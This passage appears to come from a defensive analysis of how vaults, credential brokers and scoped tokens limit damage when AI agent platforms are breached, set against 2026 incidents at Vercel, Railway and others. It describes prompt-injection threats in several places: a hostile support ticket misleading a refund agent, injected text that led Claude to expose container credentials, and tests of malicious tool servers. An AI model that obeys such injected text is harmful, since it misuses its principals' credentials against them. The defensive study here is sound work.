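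Binance has since rebuilt systems and retired the affected engineers' credentials, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* (Cabral, 2026). Binance's investigation was still open in early November, and its account had already changed from a single compromised laptop in the 30 October notice to a chain of several computers in the report four days later.

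### What companies choose to publish

According to The Hacker News (2025), only 22 companies had confirmed by early September 2025 that the Drift breach affected them. That is about 3% of Google's figure. Some of the others may have lost nothing, and some may have told their customers privately. The public knows much about Cloudflare's losses because Cloudflare decided to publish them, but a company that lost more might have had a stronger reason to keep quiet.

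A company may report a breach without explaining how it began. CyberScoop pointed out in September that Salesloft had not explained how the intruders first got into its GitHub account. Mandiant's final summary mentions GitHub access tokens but not how the intruders obtained them. Other companies that store customers' tokens therefore cannot check whether they have the same weakness.

These cases also can't give us a rate, because companies have no reason to report a year without incidents and nobody publishes the total number of connectors in use. The cases show that one supplier can expose hundreds of customers, but not what share of suppliers this happens to.

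Most of the reports involve stolen credentials, with no model fooled by hostile text. That may be because theft is easier for criminals, who can use a copied token without getting past a model. It may also be because theft is easier to detect, since it can leave unfamiliar addresses in the logs, as at Cloudflare. If the shop's agent obeyed a malicious ticket, the shop might record the refund as the agent's mistake and never look for an attacker.

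Mistakes that involve no attacker are probably even less visible. If the shop's agent refunded the wrong customers because it misread their tickets, the shop would correct the payments and perhaps restrict the payment key, but it would have no stolen data to disclose and no other victims to warn.

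## What different vault designs can and cannot protect

Most of those breaches involved copied credentials, and vaults exist mainly to make copying harder. Companies can manage their secrets in six main ways, from encrypting them in the platform's own database to tying each token to one machine.

To compare the vault designs, suppose the shop has built the lookup and the refund directly in n8n, so the platform needs all four secrets. Someone with unrestricted use of all four can reach 34,100 resource-operation pairs, while the agent's four functions can reach 17,050. The example request is a refund of the customer's duplicate charge, which requires the payment key.

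### Secrets encrypted in the platform's database

By default, n8n encrypts the payment key and stores it in its own database. When the model requests the refund, n8n decrypts the key, adds it to the request and sends the request to the payment company.

n8n has added a second layer of encryption, which is on by default from version 3.0. As n8n's *Rotate encryption keys* explains, a "data encryption key" now encrypts the credentials, and the original "instance" key encrypts the data key. The owner can replace the data key at any time, but n8n re-encrypts each record only when someone next updates it. The data keys are also in the database, so a thief with a copy of the database and the instance key can still decrypt everything in that copy.

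n8n has no way to change the instance key of an existing database. If it leaks, the owner has to move to a new installation and then replace every stored secret at the service that issued it.

### An external vault

A company on one of n8n's Enterprise plans can instead keep its secrets in a separate vault, and n8n loads each one when a workflow needs it. n8n's *Use external secret stores* lists six supported products, including HashiCorp Vault, 1Password and AWS Secrets Manager. With a vault, the database holds a reference to the payment key. For the refund, n8n fetches the real key from the vault, and the request then proceeds as before, with the key in n8n's memory.

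n8n also needs a login to the vault, which it normally stores in its database, encrypted like the other secrets. A thief with the database and the instance key could use that login to fetch the payment key, if the vault accepted connections from elsewhere. On Amazon's cloud, n8n can instead use an identity that the cloud provides to the machine it runs on, so the database contains no vault login.

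It also matters which secrets the login can read. n8n describes one Amazon policy that lets it read every secret in the account and a narrower one that covers only secrets whose names start with "n8n". If the shop kept its payroll passwords in the same vault and chose the broad policy, an intruder on the platform could read those passwords too. The vault would then expose more than the database alone did.

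The helpdesk and chat tokens would probably remain in n8n's database. The Amazon permissions that n8n asks for only allow it to list and read secrets, so it couldn't save a renewed refresh token in the vault.

### Write-only secrets

Users can enter or replace a write-only secret, but the API never returns its value. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes this feature in a beta service that runs agents for other companies. OpenAI also offers write-only secrets.

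If the shop's platform had write-only secrets, the refund would work as it did with the encrypted database, because the platform still has to decrypt the payment key. The feature protects the key from a curious employee or a thief who has stolen an administrator's login.

Users could easily get around this protection if they could make the platform send the secret to their own server. Both companies restrict this. Once a credential exists, Anthropic does not let anyone change the address to which it sends refresh tokens. At OpenAI, users who want to change the list of hosts that may receive a secret must create a new credential, which requires already knowing the secret.

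### A credential broker

With a broker, the platform sends the refund request containing a placeholder instead of the payment key. The broker, which runs outside the platform, checks that the request is going to the payment company, replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request. The payment company receives an ordinary request, and the platform never has the key.

Several companies already use or sell brokers of this kind. Anthropic and OpenAI combine one with write-only storage for code that runs in an agent's sandbox. Infisical, which makes secret-management software, also sells one. Docker has built a broker into its sandboxes, and it can fetch the secret from 1Password or AWS Secrets Manager at the moment of use. TRM Labs, a blockchain analytics company, runs a broker that reads its secrets from HashiCorp Vault. Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained*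 says Vercel, Cloudflare and LangChain offer something similar.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains why the company adopted this design. Its earlier design kept the credentials in the container where Claude's code ran, so an attacker could expose them just by writing text that persuaded Claude to look up the container's settings. With those credentials, the attacker could start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic considered giving the credentials narrower permissions, but thought this relied too much on assumptions about what Claude couldn't do with them, so it moved them out of the code's reach instead.

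This change would help the shop's agent less. The agent cannot run code or read n8n's memory, so a hostile ticket could not make it reveal the payment key even without the change.

Placeholders work only when the program sends the secret unchanged, so they fail when a program uses the secret to calculate a signature. OpenAI's proxy also supplies secrets only over HTTPS. The shop's database probably uses its own protocol, so the shop would need a small program in front of the database to hold the password. The tool server did this in the original design, and OpenAI recommends much the same solution for secrets that its proxy cannot handle.

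A broker can also let a secret through by accident. Anthropic warns that if a program uses a stored secret to obtain a session token, the new token arrives in the sandbox in readable form. By default, Anthropic's broker replaces placeholders in both the headers and the body of a request, although most services read the key from a header. Replacing them in the body is riskier because agents often build it from the content they are working on, so a secret could end up in the text of a message.

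Pluto Security reviewed Anthropic's service and found that its network limits held up in tests. But the limits were off by default, so the agent's sandbox had full internet access.

The broker becomes an attractive target because it handles everyone's secrets. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) rates its compromise as the only critical threat among the eleven in the proposal. *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents* (Posta, 2026) describes one way to reduce the damage by encrypting the stored credentials with a key that never leaves a separate key management service. An intruder who took over the broker's controller then couldn't read every user's credentials.

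### Short-lived tokens for one task

The fifth arrangement replaces the payment key with a token that works for a few minutes and only for the task at hand. When the customer's ticket arrives, a token service issues a token that the platform can use to refund only her charges. The token service keeps the permanent payment key.

The OAuth standards support both kinds of limit. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) recommends restricting an access token to one server where possible, and to particular resources and actions on that server. It also requires the server to check every request against those restrictions.

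Short-lived credentials are already common. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and GitHub issue temporary tokens, and the workflow platform Kestra can create them from secrets in an external vault, according to Kestra's *Integrate External Secret Managers*. HashiCorp Vault can also create temporary credentials.

Restricting a token to a single task is harder, because it depends on which permissions the outside service offers. If the payment company's narrowest permission is "refund any charge", someone holding a five-minute token can still refund all 5,000 charges before it expires.

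Hartman proposes a complete system for issuing such tokens to agents. The agent submits a signed request that names the service, the action, the resource and the time it needs. One component, which never handles secrets, decides whether to approve the request, and a separate component creates the token but has no part in the decision. The agent also writes a justification, which the system keeps for later investigations but ignores when deciding, so a misled agent can't get a token by writing a persuasive one. The proposal is one person's draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, with no formal standing there, and was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless renewed.

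Hartman prefers short-lived tokens to a broker that forwards every request, because such a broker slows every call and blocks them all if it fails. The agentgateway project (2026), which makes this kind of broker, objects that a temporary token still gives a reusable secret to a system that isn't trusted with one. The objection has some merit, because even a short-lived token may last long enough to be misused. Cloudflare's intruders needed only about three minutes to copy its support cases.

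For the shop, though, the token's permissions matter more than who holds it. A misled agent can refund 5,000 charges if a broker adds the full payment key to any refund request, but it could refund only this customer's charges if it held a token for her alone.

### Tokens bound to a key

In the last arrangement, a thief who steals a token can't use it without a private key as well. One standard for this is *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession*, or DPoP. The platform creates a public key and a private key, and the service that issues the token links it to the public key. For the refund, the platform sends the token with a short statement signed with the private key. The statement contains the type of request, its address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token. The payment company checks the signature before it acts.

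An older standard, mutual TLS, does much the same using the certificate the platform uses for its encrypted connection. Lodderstedt and colleagues report that both are in use. According to WorkOS, which sells login software, the social network Bluesky requires DPoP for every authorized request, and a security standard for open banking accepts it as one of two options.

DPoP cannot stop an intruder who runs code on the platform. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) states that such an intruder can create valid signatures for as long as the platform is online, even if the private key is in hardware that prevents copying. If the key is in an ordinary file, the intruder can copy it with the token and use both elsewhere.

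The intruder could also sign statements with future dates and copy them for later use. A service can prevent this by requiring each statement to include an unpredictable value that the service recently issued. The signature also does not cover the body of the request, so if the charge number is there, a valid signature does not show which charge the platform was supposed to refund.

Only two of the shop's secrets, the helpdesk and chat tokens, are OAuth tokens, so DPoP could protect 4,100 of the 34,100 pairs. For the payment key, the shop would need a simpler measure, such as asking the payment company to accept the key only from the shop's network address.

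### The shop's blast radius under each arrangement

The table shows how many pairs an attacker could reach after each of three events. In the first, the attacker has a copy of the database and n8n's encryption key, perhaps from a backup of the whole server. Without the key, the copy would not give the attacker any of the secrets under any arrangement.

The figures assume that every outside service supports the arrangement and that n8n identifies itself to the vault, broker or token service through the machine it runs on. They also assume that, in the last row, special hardware holds the private key. The customer has two charges, the original and the duplicate, so the task token for her case covers five pairs: reading one ticket, reading one record, refunding either charge and posting in one channel.

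| Arrangement | Stolen database copy, with the encryption key | Code running on the platform | Agent misled by a ticket |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encrypted in the platform's database | 34,100 | 34,100, with copied secrets | 17,050 |
| External vault | 0 | 34,100, with copied secrets | 17,050 |
| Write-only secrets | 34,100 | 34,100, with copied secrets | 17,050 |
| Broker that checks only the destination | 0 | 34,100, through the broker | 17,050 |
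| Broker that allows only the agent's four functions | 0 | 17,050, through the broker | 17,050 |
| Short-lived tokens for one ticket | 0 | 5 for each open ticket | 5 |
| Tokens bound to a key | 0 | 34,100, from the platform only | 17,050 |

Even after the shop removes the intruder from the platform, copied secrets keep working until they expire or the shop replaces them. With a broker, the intruder's access ends when the shop regains control of the platform. The same is true of bound tokens if the services prevent signing in advance.

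Some of these figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If n8n kept its vault login in the database and the login worked from anywhere, the external vault's figure would rise from 0 to 34,100. Short-lived tokens protect this well against an intruder running code on the platform only if the token service receives new tickets directly from the helpdesk. In that case, with 40 similar tickets open, the intruder could reach at most 200 pairs. If the token service relied on the platform to report new tickets, the intruder could invent tasks and gradually reach all 17,050.

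The counts also leave out data n8n has already processed. Its database includes a history of past runs, which could contain the text of old tickets. None of the six arrangements keeps that history out of a stolen copy of the database.

### Possessing a secret and using it

Only the short-lived tokens change the last column. The other arrangements restrict who can possess a secret, while a misled agent needs only to use it. The argument against relying on a vault can be set out in five premises and a conclusion:

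1. A vault controls who can obtain a copy of a secret.
2. An outside service carries out any permitted request that comes with a valid secret, whatever the purpose of the request.
3. The platform must be able to cause such requests, because otherwise the agent could not do its job.
4. Someone who controls the platform or misleads the agent can therefore cause them too, without a copy of the secret.
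5. Many harms require nothing more than such requests. Examples are refunding the wrong charges and posting customers' records in a chat channel.

Conclusion: a vault without limits on use leaves those harms in place.

The first three premises describe how the software works and are hard to dispute. Premise 4 needs a qualification, because an intruder who controls the platform can't necessarily do everything its secrets allow. A broker can inspect the request as well as its destination, which cuts the intruder's reach in the table from 34,100 pairs to 17,050. But inspecting requests is itself a limit on use, so the conclusion still holds.

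How many attacks "many" covers in premise 5 depends on what the attacker wants. An intruder who wants to read new tickets for a month, sell the access or work from another machine is much better off with a copy of the credential. DataRobot's *Credentials should never reach the model* explains that when a credential is in the model's context, an attacker can use prompt injection to turn one bad call into a token that works until it expires. Vaults and brokers prevent that, which is a good reason to use them, but an attacker who wants one large refund doesn't need the token.

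The makers of these products partly accept the argument. Anthropic's guide to deploying agents securely recommends keeping credentials in a proxy outside the agent's environment, but warns that an agent with permissive credentials for an approved site might still use that site to send data out. OpenAI lets developers list the tools an agent may call on each tool server, and its GitHub example allows only searching for and reading issues. With those two tools, the agent couldn't change any code through that connection, even if the stored GitHub token permitted it.

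The shop could set similar limits by having the broker refuse any refund that doesn't go to the ticket's author. The broker would need to get the author's identity from the helpdesk and the charge's owner from the payment company, because an intruder on the platform could falsify both if the platform supplied them. This is more work than installing a vault, and someone has to update the rule whenever the shop changes its refund policy.

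### Rotation, revocation and logs

Defenders of vaults reply that vaults have purposes besides preventing misuse. A vault also makes it easier to replace secrets regularly, revoke them in an emergency and see who used them, all of which can shorten an intrusion that the vault didn't prevent.

When HashiCorp Vault creates a temporary credential, it attaches a lease with a fixed duration, as HashiCorp's *Lease, renew, and revoke* explains. The program using the credential has to return regularly to renew the lease or get a replacement. HashiCorp says these check-ins make Vault's audit logs more valuable. When a lease ends, Vault can cancel the credential automatically. In an emergency, an administrator can cancel all credentials of one kind with a single command, or cancel a program's login, which also cancels every lease created under it.

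A company that connects n8n to HashiCorp Vault may get less protection than this, because n8n's instructions cover Vault's key-value store, which holds fixed values and does not issue leases. If the shop put its payment key there, Vault would not cancel it on a schedule. Cancelling n8n's Vault login would stop n8n from fetching the key again, but an intruder's copy would work until the shop replaced the key at the payment company.

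Products also differ in how quickly a changed secret takes effect. n8n checks an external vault for new values every five minutes by default, according to n8n's *External secrets*. Infisical's broker applies them within a minute, and Anthropic's service updates sessions that are already running. At OpenAI, an existing sandbox keeps the old secret until the developer starts a new session. Deleting a credential from OpenAI's vault neither stops a running session nor cancels the token with the company that issued it, so in an emergency an administrator would have to do both separately. Hartman adds that outside services may cache an earlier approval for a while, so some delay after a cancellation is unavoidable.

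The reply is strongest for harms that build up slowly. If an intruder on the platform is reading new tickets as they arrive, discovering the intrusion after three days rather than thirty prevents most of the loss. The shop could also see in a broker's log exactly which requests went through the broker, whereas with a copied secret it would have to ask each outside service what someone had done with it.

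Fast harms leave much less time to respond. In an invented example, an intruder on the platform sends one refund request a second through the broker. All 5,000 refunds would take about 83 minutes, so even instant cancellation would be too late if the shop noticed after three days. If the broker allowed only 20 refunds an hour, the intruder could make at most 1,440 in those three days. If reaching the limit also alerted the shop's staff, and they cut off access before the hour was up, it would lose only 20 refunds.

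## Evidence on whether vaulting limited the damage

The shop's figures are calculations, but in 2026 intruders broke into several real platforms that stored customers' secrets. Most of these platforms host other companies' applications. A customer enters its API keys and passwords as environment variables, and the platform passes them to the customer's program. The platform therefore has to be able to decrypt them, as n8n does. Which secrets the intruders obtained depended partly on how a platform stored the variables and partly on which of its systems they controlled.

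### Readable and sensitive variables at Vercel

In April 2026 Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, had two kinds of environment variable. Its dashboard and internal systems could show the value of a default variable again after a customer had entered it. If the customer marked a variable as sensitive, the dashboard hid the value and Vercel restricted internal access to it. Sensitive variables worked much like the write-only secrets that Anthropic and OpenAI offer.

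The break-in started at Context.ai, which makes AI analytics tools. According to Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026), malware stole a Context.ai employee's credentials around February, and attackers used them to enter the company's Amazon cloud account and copy the OAuth tokens of people who used Context.ai's office software. One was a Vercel employee who had connected the software to a work Google account. Vercel (2026) says that the attackers took over this Google account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and then listed and decrypted customers' non-sensitive variables.

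As in the Drift thefts, the intruders used access that someone had deliberately given to an AI product, and they did not have to mislead a model. Vercel's customers had no way to foresee the risk because they had no dealings with Context.ai.

Vercel's bulletin, which the company closed in October, mentions only non-sensitive variables among the losses. Trend Micro says that the attacker appears not to have accessed the sensitive ones. Encryption probably doesn't explain the difference. Trend Micro contradicts itself on whether the non-sensitive variables were encrypted in storage, but it quotes Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, saying that all variables were, and Vercel says that the attacker decrypted the stolen ones. Vercel's systems probably returned the values of non-sensitive variables, but not sensitive ones, to anyone with an employee's access.

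This is close to a natural experiment, because the same intruder encountered two kinds of storage on the same platform in the same weeks and apparently got secrets from only one. The result also fits the design analysis, in which write-only storage protects a secret from someone with a stolen login but not from someone who can run code on the platform.

The strength of this comparison depends on numbers that Vercel has not published. Customers had to mark each sensitive variable themselves, so few may have been marked. If 5% of all variables were marked and the intruder read 20 at random, there would be a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that none of the 20 was marked, even if marking had no effect. If the intruder read 200, the chance would be below 0.01%. The real chances would be higher, because variables belong to projects, and a customer who marks one as sensitive probably marks others too.

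The intruder may also not have tried to get the sensitive variables, since the others were easier to read and included many keys. Customers' own programs still had to receive the sensitive values, so an intruder who could change one of those programs might have been able to make it reveal them. Vercel does advise customers to look for unexpected deployments.

Outsiders also have to rely on Vercel's reading of its own logs. When Vercel widened its review, it found that the attacker had compromised a few more accounts than it had first counted. It also found signs of compromise in a few other accounts, but concluded that those problems had not started on its systems.

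There is a little evidence of what happened to the stolen values. One customer reported that OpenAI had warned him about a leaked API key on 10 April, nine days before Vercel announced the breach, and said that the key had never existed outside Vercel. Trend Micro points out that this is a single public report and doesn't prove that Vercel knew of the breach by then. Someone also offered what they said was Vercel data for sale on a criminal forum, but nobody has verified the claim.

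This is decent evidence that write-only storage helps against a stolen login, though it can't show how much. It also shows the risk of making the protection optional. Trend Micro expects few developers to use a protection they have to turn on for every secret, and Vercel lists stronger defaults among its improvements since the breach.

### A key service that worked for the intruder at Railway

In October 2026 an intruder twice got around the encryption protecting customers' variables at Railway, another hosting company. Railway stored the variables encrypted in a database and used a key management service to decrypt them, so in principle a thief who copied only the database would get nothing useful.

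The first route went through the machines where Railway builds its customers' applications. Each machine ran builds for several customers. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026), in *Incident Report*, explain that the intruder exploited an unknown flaw on 20 October to read some of a machine's files, including one that contained a credential the build servers used with other internal systems.

Railway had intended the credential only for build work, such as saving finished applications. But it also ran Temporal, a workflow engine, to schedule builds, and Temporal accepted the credential as coming from a trusted client. Temporal's build histories contained the variables and secrets that customers had passed to their builds. According to *$740 тыс. за чужие ИИ-запросы* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian summary of the incident report, the intruder read the histories of 353 builds.

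Encrypting the main database did not protect these copies. The shop would have the same problem if n8n's record of past runs contained a password that a customer had pasted into a ticket. Temporal also acted as a confused deputy, because it gave the intruder records meant only for Railway's own scheduling software.

One of the 353 builds was for Railway's own support site, and the build credential let the intruder fetch a copy of the company's internal code. An alert reached an engineer at 13:58 UTC, six and a half hours after the break-in. Railway replaced the credential at 17:28 but did not yet know that the intruder had the code. Cooper and colleagues say the intruder used AI agents to search for further weaknesses and could move through the systems very quickly.

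The second route started with a mistake in how Railway's cloud systems determined which logins to trust. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* reports that the intruder exploited this mistake to obtain temporary cloud credentials. The intruder used these to find a login for the database of encrypted variables, along with information on how to decrypt them. Antipov reports that the intruder then sent requests to the key management service from 04:42 to 07:14 UTC on 21 October, mostly to get keys for AI providers.

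The intruder apparently used Railway's own service to do the decrypting, much as the Binance thieves used the exchange's signing service to approve their transactions. The cloud credentials were temporary, but that gave no protection because the intruder could use them immediately.

Railway says no more than 1.85% of its workspaces, or about 100,000, were affected. If the intruder decrypted variables in all of them, the rate was about 11 workspaces a second, and decrypting the whole platform at that rate would have taken nearly six days. An intruder with a copy of the database and the encryption key could have done this outside Railway's systems, without time pressure. The key service may therefore have limited the damage by requiring a request for each decryption while Railway was trying to shut the intruder out. But the intruder was choosing which secrets to take, so the low percentage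 could simply reflect a preference for AI keys.

Railway could tell from its logs which customers' variables the intruder could have decrypted, but not which values the intruder got. Three days after the first announcement, EconoTimes' *Railway Says Variables in Up to 100,000 Workspaces Could Have Been Exposed* (2026) pointed out that the 1.85% figure was an upper limit, not a confirmed count.

Thieves ran up about $740,000 in charges for AI models on customers' accounts. Railway is asking the AI providers for refunds and has promised to cover whatever they refuse to refund. It also confirmed that tokens belonging to 1,852 users, including GitHub OAuth tokens, were compromised, and it revoked them. It found no sign that anyone had used these tokens to log in to Railway accounts or that the intruder had entered customers' databases.

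Cooper (2026) told customers in *Security Disclosure* to replace every variable they had stored with Railway. This advice came on the evening of 21 October, more than 13 hours after the intruder's last known request to the key service. By then Railway had asked AI providers to revoke the affected keys. But it had also paused all deployments, and it did not restore builds on every plan until the following night. Customers could cancel a stolen key straight away, but some probably had to wait to give their program a new one.

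### Northflank and Trigger.dev

Northflank's breach became public nine days after Railway's. The company runs applications and databases for its customers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026), it received a threat alert from the security company Wiz on 30 October. Engineers looked at the alert within a minute and first changed the network rules 19 minutes after it arrived.

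They were still too late to be sure of protecting the secrets. About two hours after the alert, Northflank told customers: "Assume all environment variables have been decrypted. Disable/rotate all keys." According to KIberblick's *Northflank* (2026), the warning covered every kind of secret customers could store there, including those shared across a whole account.

Northflank's wording implies that it encrypted the variables, but the company had not said where it kept the encryption keys, how the attackers got in, or how many customers the breach affected. Customers reported that strangers had used their AI keys. The warning to assume the worst does not establish that the intruders decrypted everything, so it would be wrong to count Northflank as a case in which all the secrets were lost.

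Of the four breaches, Trigger.dev's is the closest to the middle layer, because Trigger.dev is itself a workflow platform. It had already lost code in the Shai-Hulud attack of November 2025. Allam (2026), in *Security Disclosure*, reported on 1 November that an attacker had accessed environment variables for a subset of organisations. The company blocked the exploit and emailed the affected account owners. Its short statement does not cover how the company stored the variables, how long they stayed valid or whether anyone misused them.

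| Platform | Storage of the variables | How long stolen secrets worked | Misuse reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vercel | Readable by default, write-only if marked sensitive | Until customers or issuers cancelled them, unless they expired first | One customer's alert about a leaked OpenAI key |
| Railway | Encrypted, with a key management service | Until customers or issuers cancelled them, unless they expired first | About $740,000 in AI charges |
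| Northflank | Apparently encrypted, details undisclosed | Until customers or issuers cancelled them, unless they expired first | Use of customers' AI keys, amount undisclosed |
| Trigger.dev | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None in its statement |

These platforms stored whatever values their customers entered, so the service that issued a key usually decided when it expired. Nothing in the companies' accounts suggests that customers' programs used their keys through a broker. The breaches therefore provide much more evidence about encrypted storage than about brokers or single-task tokens.

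The losses in the table are also a poor basis for ranking the four designs. Railway published a long report with a total for the misuse, while Trigger.dev published a few sentences. The company with the largest known loss may simply have investigated and disclosed the most.

### Thirty minutes and four days

The clearest evidence on how long a stolen secret must stay valid to be useful comes from *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026). The paper follows what happened to two keys for Amazon Bedrock, a service that runs AI models, after thieves took them from a supplier it does not name.

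The thieves tested both keys within 30 minutes of the reported theft. For the next few days, they made only 14 to 120 calls a day with each key, apparently to check that it still worked. Four days after the first test, they began using one key heavily, making about 800,000 calls over 30 hours. Roughly 90% succeeded. The calls stopped when someone dealt with the key.

If the owner had replaced the key within the first three days, the thieves would have gained almost nothing. No company could realistically have warned its customers before the first test, but that test did little harm. This supports the argument that vaults are valuable because they speed up replacement. A token valid for one hour would have expired long before the heavy use started.

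Thieves could adapt by acting faster if most keys expired within an hour. The people who copied Cloudflare's support cases needed only three minutes, and someone who wants to run up an AI bill could start immediately instead of waiting four days. Short lifetimes would still limit the bill, because at the average rate in this case, a thief could make about 27,000 calls in an hour, compared with 800,000 over the thirty hours.

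Limits on use would have helped too. The stolen key's policy let the thieves spread their calls across Amazon's regions, so Amazon's rate limits blocked only about 6% of the calls. A company that needed Bedrock in only one region could have restricted its key to that region and made the theft less profitable, whether or not the key was in a vault. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of BleepingComputer's coverage, the two cases together came to about 2.5 million calls and $100,000.

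A platform's own credentials also need to expire. An attacker used leaked internal credentials to breach Zeabur, a smaller hosting company, on 14 and 15 October. *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Zeabur's administrator tokens had no expiry date and had not changed since January 2024. Zeabur had replaced credentials after an earlier breach in August but missed these. The attacker read about 3.2 million variable records from 321,810 accounts, and the company is shutting down.

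Zeabur's case weakens the claim that central storage makes secrets easy to replace. It can be easy to replace the secrets in the store, but somebody still has to remember to replace the credentials that open it.

Making credentials temporary does little to limit the damage if an intruder can keep requesting new ones, as in the breach of the data company Qubole. Qubole's customers had set up their Amazon accounts to trust Qubole's account, so Qubole could request temporary access whenever it needed to. From 14 to 26 October, an intruder used credentials from Qubole's account to make the same kind of request. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) found that the intruder collected secrets and read stored data in several customers' accounts.

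### Flaws in the vaults themselves

Adding a vault also adds software that can have flaws. In August 2025, the security firm Cyata disclosed nine flaws in HashiCorp Vault and five in CyberArk Conjur, another widely used vault.

Several of the HashiCorp flaws weakened the login, for instance by letting an attacker get around the lockout that follows repeated wrong passwords. Another let a user with high privileges run commands on the vault's server. The Conjur flaws were more alarming because Cyata could chain them to run commands without an account. Both companies released fixes. Cyata's research shows what an attacker could have done, but not whether anyone did it.

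If the shop kept its four secrets in a vault with a chain of flaws like Conjur's, an intruder who could reach the vault could get access to all 34,100 resource-operation pairs without breaking into n8n. The earlier table did not cover attacks on the vault. Its figure of 0 for the external vault still holds for a thief who has only a copy of n8n's database. The shop could reduce the risk by letting only the workflow platform connect to the vault and by installing the vault's fixes as promptly as n8n's.

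More recent flaws lie in the connections between vaults and other software. For example, n8n did not check who could request a vault secret, and Luo and colleagues found mix-ups in token vaults. Railway's intruder also did not need a flaw in the key management service. In all these cases, the store relied on a trusted program when it released or accepted secrets.

### Keeping secrets away from agents

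Breaches at hosting companies can't show what happens when an agent reads a hostile message but has no access to its own keys. Researchers could test this directly by running the same agent against the same attacks twice, first with its keys in its environment and then with a broker holding them. They would need to count leaked keys and harmful actions separately, because a broker should bring the number of leaked keys close to zero but may not reduce the number of harmful actions.

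Shaikh and Montaruli tested hostile tool servers. They did not compare agents with and without a broker, but their results allow a rough estimate of the difference. A secret verifiably reached the attacker in about one in eight of their successful attacks.

A broker that prevented all the confirmed thefts and nothing else would have lowered the attack success rate from 22.9% to about 20%. In another 23% of the successes, something contacted the attacker's server, but the researchers could not confirm that a secret arrived. Preventing all of those as well would have lowered the rate to about 15%, so most of the successful attacks would still have succeeded.

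This estimate probably overstates how many attacks the broker would prevent, since it assumes that every stolen secret was a credential that a broker could have held. But it also treats every successful attack as equally serious. A stolen payment key could do far more harm than a single unwanted call, so a company could reasonably want the broker even if it prevented only one attack in eight.

Defending against the remaining attacks requires limits on what the agent may do, such as those Alhindi tested. A broker without such limits would forward a harmful request with a valid key attached.

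### One store or many

The main objection to vaults is that they put many secrets in one place. Trend Micro estimates that a Vercel project commonly has 10 to 30 variables, so a company with 50 projects could have 500 to 1,500 credentials on the platform. An attacker who breaks into the platform can steal credentials for many services without breaking into each one.

Concentration doesn't automatically increase the average loss. Suppose that 1,000 shops each keep their own secrets and that each has a 3% chance of a breach in a given year. On average, 30 shops would lose their secrets every year. If all 1,000 used one supplier with a 1% chance of a breach, the average would be only 10, although in a bad year all of them would lose their secrets together. The supplier would be the worse choice on average only if its own chance of a breach were above 3%. (These numbers are invented.)

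Attackers may push that chance up, because a supplier with 1,000 customers is worth much more effort to attack than one shop. Incidents in the autumn of 2026 suggest that they do. Read and McCarthy list nine AI developer platforms that disclosed incidents in October alone. They found no single flaw linking the attacks, but every public report described intruders looking for stored variables, especially those that gave access to AI models. Nobody has published the total number of such platforms, so the nine cases can't be turned into a yearly rate, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a specialist supplier is safe because security is its job.

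One stolen secret can also lead to many others. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that attackers used an unrevoked master key to steal GitHub tokens and publish a malicious version of a software package. That version stole credentials from the machines where people installed it.

Defenders of central storage reply that it gives someone an overview. Railway could ask AI providers to revoke keys in bulk, and Northflank could warn all its customers within hours of an alert. If the same keys had been in files on thousands of computers, most owners would never have known about a theft, and nobody could have acted for all of them. Vercel's records of who had read which variables also helped it find victims it had missed at first.

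But the platforms were much better at warning people than at replacing secrets. Northflank began offering automatic secret replacement for its databases only after the breach, when it also turned on audit logs for all customers, including those on free plans. Acquia, which hosts websites, had to do much the same as Railway when it discovered an intrusion in November. Acquia's *Customer and Partner actions* (2026), updated on 2 December, tells all customers to delete and reissue the credentials in their environments and to check the logs of every service that had issued one.

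A customer with 1,000 credentials would need a long time for that work, while the thieves in Wiz's case tested their keys within half an hour. So the reply is strongest for vaults that create temporary credentials and can cancel them automatically, as HashiCorp Vault can. It is much weaker for stores of fixed API keys, which most customers in these breaches seem to have had.

The objection is stronger against a platform that thousands of companies share than against a vault that one company runs. The shop's four secrets are already together in n8n's database, so moving them to the shop's own vault would not concentrate them further. The risk would grow if the shop also stored other systems' secrets there and let n8n read them.
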